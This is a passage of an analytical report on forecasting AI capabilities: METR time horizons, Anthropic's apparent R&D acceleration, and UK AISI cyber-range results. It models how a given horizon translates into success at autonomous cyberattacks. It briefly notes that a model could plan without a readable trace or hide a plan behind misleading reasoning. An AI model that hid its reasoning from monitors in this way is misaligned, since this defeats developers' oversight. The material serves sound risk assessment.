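Converting between scales can go wrong even over a short distance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of Mythos Preview, converted the model's jump on the index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, that gives 87 hours. METR's interval for an early version of the model had an upper bound of 55 hours. METR's measurements are unreliable in this range, so the 87-hour figure may not be wrong, but the conversion can't replace a measurement.

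### Is there a right vertical axis?

Some critics of these graphs argue that AI capability has no scale with equal intervals. One degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark takes as much improvement as going from 80% to 90%. The index has the same problem, because its intervals come from the assumed logistic curve, and other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

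Time horizons have real units, but hours are an odd measure of ability. The time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, a larger gain in hours than all previous progress in computing, yet few people would say that ability improved that much. Taking logarithms avoids this problem but assumes that each doubling counts the same, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be false for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

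The objection weakens forecasts of dates less than it weakens claims about how much models have improved. If a danger begins at a horizon of 100 hours, the best model reaches that horizon on the same day whether the graph shows hours, logarithms of hours or index points. The same is true of any other scale that keeps models in the same order.

A forecaster has to extend the graph on some scale, though. Suppose the best horizon was two hours a year ago and is eight hours now, and the danger begins at 32. On a logarithmic scale, the threshold is one year away. On a scale of hours, at six more hours a year, it is four years away. The forecaster has to assume that progress is regular on one of these scales, but not that either measures true ability. More history can help the forecaster choose. If the horizon was half an hour two years ago, a straight line fits all three points on the logarithmic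 scale but not on the scale of hours. METR's record rules out steady growth in hours in this way. It doesn't rule out the milder bends in the reanalysis, so the forecaster still has to decide whether the trend is straight or bent on the logarithmic scale.

### The acceleration of 2024

The fourth premise is easy to defend because two of the trends have visibly broken, both by speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, reaching about 15 points a year. METR's doubling times show a similar change. The obvious explanation is that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. A forecaster relying only on the older trend would have expected roughly half the progress that followed.

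Part of the change may come from the tests. In the same period, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, programming and long reasoning, which suited the new models. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones, and the trend bends near the point where the two sets meet. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look faster once models reached them. The tests could then be exaggerating the change in both the index and the time horizon, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems. Whether or not the tests explain the change, the recent slope is the better guide to the next few doublings of the time horizon, because the models are now on the longer tasks.

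Since then, the public index has risen at a steady rate. An Epoch analysis from September 2026 puts its growth at 14 points a year since September 2024. The evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside one company.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A developer that uses its own models to build better ones changes the conditions that produced the trend. METR studied how far this had gone at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to interviews, data on computing power and benchmark scores of unreleased models. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) on November 5.

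According to the report, as quoted by The Indian Express, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's version of the index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

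An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October. Outsiders who track only public releases therefore see an acceleration late or not at all.

The 1.9 also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The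 choice of tests also matters. The guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other work done by agents, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's index. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

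If the same acceleration applied to time horizons, they would grow from 16 to 167 hours in 150 days instead of the 300 forecast at the start of this section. METR's 89-day doubling time, which covers roughly the period it used as a baseline for Anthropic, would halve to about 45 days. This conversion is speculative because it assumes that the old relationship between index and horizon still holds for the newest models.

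### AI or money?

METR guessed that Anthropic's use of AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called the guess very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI systems contributed mostly by helping human researchers, and have produced few fully autonomous results so far.

The main rival explanation is money, which buys computing power, staff and data. METR was confident that training compute was not responsible. Anthropic's training compute was growing no faster than before, and steady growth in one input cannot by itself explain a doubling in the rate of progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but none can explain why it lasted.

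Part of what METR attributes to AI still depends on spending, because AI agents that write code and run experiments use computing power that Anthropic has to pay for. If Anthropic stopped increasing its budget for agents, AI's contribution might stop growing too. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

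Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would help other developers go faster too. Without the removed evidence, readers must rely largely on METR's judgement that AI is the main cause. The measured rise in the index is better supported, since METR could publish its interval and the results of alternative analyses.

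### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR measured about a doubling in the pace of progress, so Anthropic was either close to its threshold for automated research or had already passed it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) document that Anthropic's own account changed quickly during 2026.

| 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
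|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI speeds up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the report | The best estimate is just below 2 and probably too high, but a factor above 2 is plausible |
| October 26 | Prospectus for selling shares to the public | The company may notice an acceleration only after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | The company may be about to meet the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
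| November 9 | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In May 2026, METR had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because they relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. One leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not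 crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded after reading the October investigation that they had crossed it by then, according to the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors).

The dispute is partly about the baseline. Zinner notes that the policy compares current progress both with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much and with the progress Anthropic would now expect without AI's help. On METR's central guesses, progress is now 2.0 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be multiplying progress by 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7. Progress would therefore have doubled relative to the first baseline, but may not have doubled relative to the second.

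This threshold is also an exception to the rule that crossing dates don't depend on the scale. To tell whether a year brought two years' worth of progress, someone has to extrapolate the old trend, and the result depends on the scale on which that trend was regular.

The crossing therefore has no agreed date even after the event. People with access to the company's private data place it before July 15, between July and October, or, as in Anthropic's filing, in the future. An outsider extending a public curve would have been unlikely to date it more precisely. In the terms used earlier, the declaration date is November 10, about four months after the earliest plausible ability date.

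Anthropic's declaration still uses a trend as a warning, because it rests on an expected doubling. This matters, Zinner explains, because by the time benchmark scores reveal faster progress, the research that produced it is already over. But METR's redacted material includes the forecasts for future models, so outsiders know that Anthropic expects a doubling but not when, or which models it has in mind. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis of how fast it is progressing. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination by November 12.

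### How trend forecasts have done

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a good test because she gave a full range of outcomes. On January 14, she predicted the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and extending that trend gave slightly under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. She gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

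Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. By March 5 Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, and she expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December on software tasks like those in METR's suite. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the interval around it was so wide. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once each, though it solved only four reliably.

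Her January forecast was wrong because of its doubling time, not its method. Opus 4.5 came out about 400 days before the end of 2026. Over that period, a five-hour time horizon grows to about 21 hours if it doubles every 196 days, about 41 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and about 113 hours if it doubles every 89 days. METR published the 89-day figure two weeks after her forecast. The calculation that fits her revised view was therefore also a trend extrapolation, based on more recent data. It is hard to know which part of a trend to trust before the next few points arrive, and a forecaster who always uses the latest slope will sometimes extend a temporary spurt.

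*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that forecasters should generally expect trends to continue. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling, and energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to slow. Some trends do end, as when the airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h after several generations of engine. But anyone who predicts that a trend will end soon should be able to name the limit that will stop it, as an engineer could have done for aircraft. The essay picks striking failures and doesn't count how often predicted slowdowns came on time, so it shows that forecasters often predict slowdowns too early but doesn't establish the error rate.

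The essay recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. The usual formula gives a trend that has lasted T years a probability of T/(T + x) of lasting at least x more. If AI's current era of growth began in 2019, it was about seven years old in early 2026, and its chance of ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%. The faster growth since 2024 was only about two years old, so the chance that this faster pace would end within two years was 50%.

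*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development, was a bolder forecast, and many readers thought it far too fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares the scenario with METR's findings and places the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of it. The comparison covers one measure at one company, and the speed-up could be anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3, which is too wide a range for a comparison accurate to the month. The estimate does suggest that more cautious forecasters were too low. According to the same commentary, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

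In 2024, and again at Anthropic after October 2025, conditions changed and progress sped up, so the older trend would have given dates that were too late. Critics usually cite the fourth premise for the opposite concern, that a trend may not reach a dangerous level on time. For a developer that wants a warning, the cautious choice is to use the shortest recent doubling time, even though it may prove too short half of the time.

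## From a time horizon to a particular threat

Suppose a forecaster knows that the best model has a 50% time horizon of exactly ten hours on software tasks, and wants to predict whether the model could carry out a cyberattack that would take a specialist 40 hours. The answer depends on how many failures the attacker can tolerate and how closely the attack resembles METR's tasks.

### One success in fifty attempts, or no failures

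Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a formula that turns a time horizon into a chance of success on a task of any length. He assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that every minute of human working time in a task carries the same risk of failure, however far the model has already got. Success then falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

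P(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and T50 is the model's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the model's chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The 40-hour attack is four half-lives long, so a single attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of success, or about 6%. If the attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (15/16)^50, or 96%.

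An attacker may instead need 99% reliability, perhaps because one mistake would expose them. At that reliability, the formula limits the model to tasks 1.45% as long as its 50% horizon, or about 9 minutes. The same model is therefore either a serious threat on a 40-hour attack or unfit for any task longer than 9 minutes, depending on the consequences of failure.

To complete the 40-hour attack with 99% reliability, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 2,760 hours. That is about eight doublings from ten hours, or nearly three years at four months per doubling. The first two doublings raise the 50% horizon to 40 hours, and the other six raise the model's reliability on the 40-hour attack from 50% to 99%.

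The estimated wait also assumes that horizons at every level of reliability grow at the same rate. This holds for the two levels METR has measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, gives doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. But its task set was too small to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

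### How well the constant-hazard model fits

A constant hazard makes sense if a task is a long chain of steps that must all succeed and the model rarely recovers from a mistake. The formula implies that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He judged that his curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, but he ran no formal comparison.

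In February 2026, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, Ord changed his mind and accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure per minute probably falls as a task proceeds. The new curve, a Weibull curve, replaces the exponent t/T50 with (t/T50)^k. The hazard falls when k is below 1, and the estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6. Models with k below 1 do better than the constant-hazard formula predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

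The table shows the results of three curves for the model with a ten-hour horizon. The logistic curve has the same slope as in the earlier examples (β = 0.6), and the last column is based on an assumed doubling time of four months.

| Curve | Success on a 40-hour task | Longest task at 99% reliability | Wait until 99% at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6% | 9 minutes | 2.7 years |
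| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 20% | 31 seconds | 4.1 years |
| Logistic | 23% | 3 minutes | 3.2 years |

Under the revision, the danger comes sooner from an attacker who needs only one success, because at 20% per attempt, about 14 independent attempts give the same 96% chance of succeeding at least once that previously took 50. The danger comes later from an operation that must not fail. The curves differ most at high reliability, where there is least data. Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

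Even the falling hazard may appear only because the data mix easier and harder tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, each with a constant hazard. The model would then complete 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that matched this rate would imply 4% success on ten-hour tasks, but the model would complete 25%, because nearly all its successes at that length would come from the easier half. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data, however precise, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

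Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four straight successes should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. An analysis that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 times shorter. The outcomes of repeated runs are therefore more alike than they would be under a constant hazard.

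Zhao finds no evidence from such comparisons that the hazard falls within a task, and some evidence against it for the five strongest models in METR's original data. The result relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and on METR's newer suite it depends on whether the human times are measured or estimated. Errors may compound as a task goes on, or human time may be a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI, and either could explain the result. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations. Until they do, it is better to treat the three rows of the table as a range than as competing answers.

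### When attempts are not independent

The 96% figure is based on the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. But METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. In a reanalysis reported by Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets.

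Suppose the model has no chance on three quarters of 40-hour attacks and a 25% chance per attempt on the rest. The average is still about 6%. But 50 attempts at one particular attack can now succeed only if that attack is in the feasible quarter, so the chance of at least one success falls from 96% to 25%. More attempts would barely raise that chance, because ten are usually enough if the attack is feasible.

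Failures can also alert defenders. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, because the victim notices and closes the way in, the chance of success is only 40%, even if the attempts are independent.

| Assumption about the 50 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent, with no detection | 96% |
| Independent, with a 10% risk of detection at each failure | 40% |
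| Only a quarter of attacks feasible, with no detection | 25% |
| Only a quarter of attacks feasible, with a 10% risk of detection | 19% |

The attacker's aim determines which row applies. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to attack that ministry, and may find that the model can never do it. A criminal who will take money from any company can attack 50 of them. Their weaknesses differ, and an alarm at one company may not alert the others, so the attempts are much closer to independent. The criminal threat can therefore arrive well before the espionage threat, even if both attackers use the same model with the same time horizon.

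An attacker can also avoid starting again after every failure. If the attacker can check the work after each ten-hour stretch and repeat only the part that failed, the constant-hazard formula gives an average of eight ten-hour runs for the whole attack, compared with 16 attempts at the full 40 hours without checks. Checking helps only if mistakes are visible at each stage and do no lasting damage.

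Correlation between runs also weakens the 9-minute limit. At 99% reliability, the constant-hazard formula would limit GPT-5 to two-minute tasks, yet GPT-5 succeeded in every run on some tasks that take people about two hours. An attacker who knew which tasks those were could rely on the model for much longer work than the formula suggests. The model's true reliability on those tasks is unclear, because a model with an 89% success rate on a task would pass all six of METR's usual runs about half the time.

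### Other fields

A ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks is weak evidence about performance on other kinds of tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the measurement beyond software and research and found similar exponential growth in other fields, but horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

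Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve operating ordinary computer programs. People took a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. By contrast, AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. An early version of METR's comparison put the time horizon for computer use at roughly a hundredth of the horizons in most other fields.

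If both horizons double every four months, a hundredfold gap puts the shorter one 6.6 doublings, or just over two years, behind. The gap can matter even when the weaker skill is a small part of the operation. Suppose an attack takes 39 hours of programming, for which the model's horizon is ten hours, and one hour of working through a company's office software, for which its horizon is six minutes. Under the constant-hazard formula, the model completes the programming about 7% of the time but the whole attack only about once in 15,000 attempts. If a human accomplice does the office work, the attack's chance of success rises to about 7%. AI could therefore become dangerous as a criminal's assistant years before it becomes dangerous acting alone.

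The programming in this example is close to METR's own tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute tracks a separate horizon for cyber work. Biological weapons are a harder case because much of the work happens in a laboratory, and METR's software tasks include no laboratory work.

A horizon also depends on whether the model can reason in writing, which a developer can search for signs of a harmful plan. In one estimate from 2026, the horizon for answers without written reasoning was about 3 minutes and doubled roughly once a year. At that rate, it would take more than five years to reach two hours. This horizon is more relevant to threats in which an AI has to plan without leaving a readable trace, although a model might also hide a plan by writing misleading reasoning.

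### Tidy tests and messy work

Real work often lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. Lee notes that workplace tasks tend to depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the work was done well.

METR rated many of its tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the average was 3.2 and that no task scored above 8, whereas METR would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks, and they struggled most where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. METR also found that models scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it.

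This protects against some threats more than others. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to search for information and may face defenders who react, so the work is messy. But some steps give clear feedback, since a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. Automated research is further from METR's conditions, because there is no quick test of whether an experiment is worth running.

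### What OpenAI and Google measured on their own work

In 2026 Google and OpenAI published success rates for tasks that their researchers gave to AI agents. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares these rates with forecasts based on METR's chart. He finds that on real work, AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

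Naam used Epoch's index and METR's results to derive 80% horizons of roughly six and nine hours. These were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, respectively. He concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about what AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

Part of the gap comes from whose time is used as the unit. An expert who knows a project well might be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR hires. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about three- or fourfold. For some threats METR's unit is better, since an attacker who breaks into a company's systems is also new to them. For automated research the company's unit is more relevant, because the AI would be replacing people who know the project.

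OpenAI's own report of November 18 gives the success rates for two lengths of task.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are another test of the constant-hazard model. The tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first, so under the model each success rate should be the square of the one above it, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were well above that, as expected if some tasks are much easier for agents than others of the same length.

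The table also suggests why Naam sees such slow progress. If each task takes the geometric mean of its range's endpoints, a logistic curve through the two March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, and one through the October figures gives about 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling roughly every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% estimates lie far outside the measured range. But if the pattern is real, agents at OpenAI quickly became able to do longer tasks some of the time and hardly improved at doing short ones dependably. That would raise more concern about attackers who can retry than about operations that must not fail.

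The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length, so a forecaster who knew only how long a task takes would miss most of the variation in success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

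### Why these figures are hard to compare

OpenAI measures success on the tasks its researchers choose to delegate, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. The company warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, which can raise or lower the success rate. Suppose a new model raises success from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. If researchers delegated four easy tasks for every hard one, the old model succeeded 68% of the time. If encouraging results then lead them to make 70% of the tasks hard, the new model succeeds 55% of the time, even though it is better at both kinds. The rate will also rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learn which tasks suit the agents.

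The definition of success differs too. In data that OpenAI published in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The November report counts tasks that agents completed on their own, so a forecaster can't join the two sets of figures into one trend. Neither set uses METR's rule that a scoring program must accept the result. Google published figures for a single period, so they show no trend.

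These problems make Naam's factors of 33 and 41 rough estimates, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. At four months per doubling, a constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by only about 20 months. A growing gap would delay it by more, but a few months of data from one company are too little to show how fast the gap is growing.

A short time horizon on real work also doesn't show that a threshold is far away. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement compares a model's impact with that of a mid-career engineer. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (Infobae, 2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll was small and measured preferences, not results. Still,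 researchers can find an agent more useful than a colleague even if it is reliable only on short tasks, because they can run many agents at once and discard failed attempts.

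## Forecasts and outcomes in cyber and biology

General trends are indirect evidence about any particular threat. For cyberattacks and biology, people have also forecast results on tests designed with the threat in mind, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

### The time horizon for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures time horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small practice system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, staff timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new results are comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

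In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. Three months later it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Over two years, the first estimate gives an eightfold increase and the second about a 34-fold increase. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

By a rough calculation, a forecast based on either trend could have been more than a year late. Going from a horizon of 16 minutes to one of eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison probably overstates the error, because other models available at the time of Sonnet 4.5 may have been better at cyber tasks, and six tasks are too few to establish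 a horizon.

AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a sensible test of how well AISI had measured past growth, but a forecaster who used the same range for plausible future growth would have excluded the growth that followed. AISI did not offer its curve as a prediction. It wrote that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, and that the two new models might be an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

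AISI could no longer use the task suite to settle that question. The longest task takes 12 hours, and without the token limit the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

### From half an attack to a whole one

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete many steps in sequence. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network. Attacking it requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

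AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI concluded from this that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

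A tester who knew only Opus 4.6's average could have seen that a complete attack was close. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, a model that averages 16 steps would succeed at about 95.3% of the steps it tries and complete all 32 in about 22% of attempts. A model that averages 22 steps would succeed at 97.6% of the steps it tries and complete the attack in 46% of attempts.

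Both predictions were higher than the results. Opus 4.6 never finished, and Mythos Preview finished 30% of the time. With only ten attempts each, the gap may be partly luck, since a model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. Some steps are also probably much harder than others, so a model can get halfway and then get stuck. The average therefore worked as a warning, but nobody could have used it to tell whether the first complete attack was two months or a year away.

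The result also depended on how many tokens the model could use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached that limit, so its results may understate its ability. On the other hand, the range had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the tests could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

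### Two successes, then 181

Anthropic compared the same two models on a narrower skill, turning known software flaws into working attacks. By Anthropic's count, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts using flaws in the Firefox browser, and both attacks worked only in the company's test environment. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it counted 181 working attacks and 29 partial successes.

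*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), by Cheng, Lucas and others at Anthropic, calls this a "step-change". Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, but AISI found a large improvement between the same two models on a test that Anthropic did not design.

Anthropic described Opus 4.6's two successes as concerning when it published them, about a month before it announced Mythos Preview. If the true success rate was one in 200, an evaluator who made only 50 attempts had a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and might have reported that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic had this warning only because it paid about $4,000 for several hundred attempts.

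### What the general index showed

The jump in cyber ability was much less visible in general measures of AI progress. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus cites a graph by Naam on which Mythos Preview was not far off the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index. He was responding to alarm about METR's time horizon for the model, and objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar. This doesn't account for AISI's result, because Mythos Preview also exceeded the trend in AISI's horizon, which requires 80% success.

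Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies the index's method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks alone. On this cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

A large change in one part can barely move an average, as Ganguli and colleagues observed of average loss. If, as a simplification, a tenth of a general index reflects cyber skill, a model seven months ahead in cyber and on trend in everything else would be about three weeks ahead on the index. That lead would be too small to notice among the usual differences between models.

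*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that Mythos Preview was a large jump from Opus 4.6 on the general index, though others thought its score looked ordinary. The two readings are compatible if Opus 4.6 was below the trend line, since a large step up from there could end close to the line. They would still give a forecaster different impressions of how fast AI was progressing.

Even an index for cyber alone combines skills that improved at different rates. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a jump in exploiting known flaws, but not in finding new ones. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their software, so the rise may come from more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl,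 a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

The general index therefore did not show the jump in exploitation, and a developer watching only that index would have had little reason to prepare for Mythos Preview's attacks in particular. Partial results, namely the 16-step average and the two successes in Firefox, would have given the developer good reason to prepare, although neither figure indicated how large the next improvement would be.

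### A range meant to last

After Mythos Preview, AISI built harder ranges, the hardest of which was called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had declared Critical in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both solved it.

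Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cyber range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive said AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

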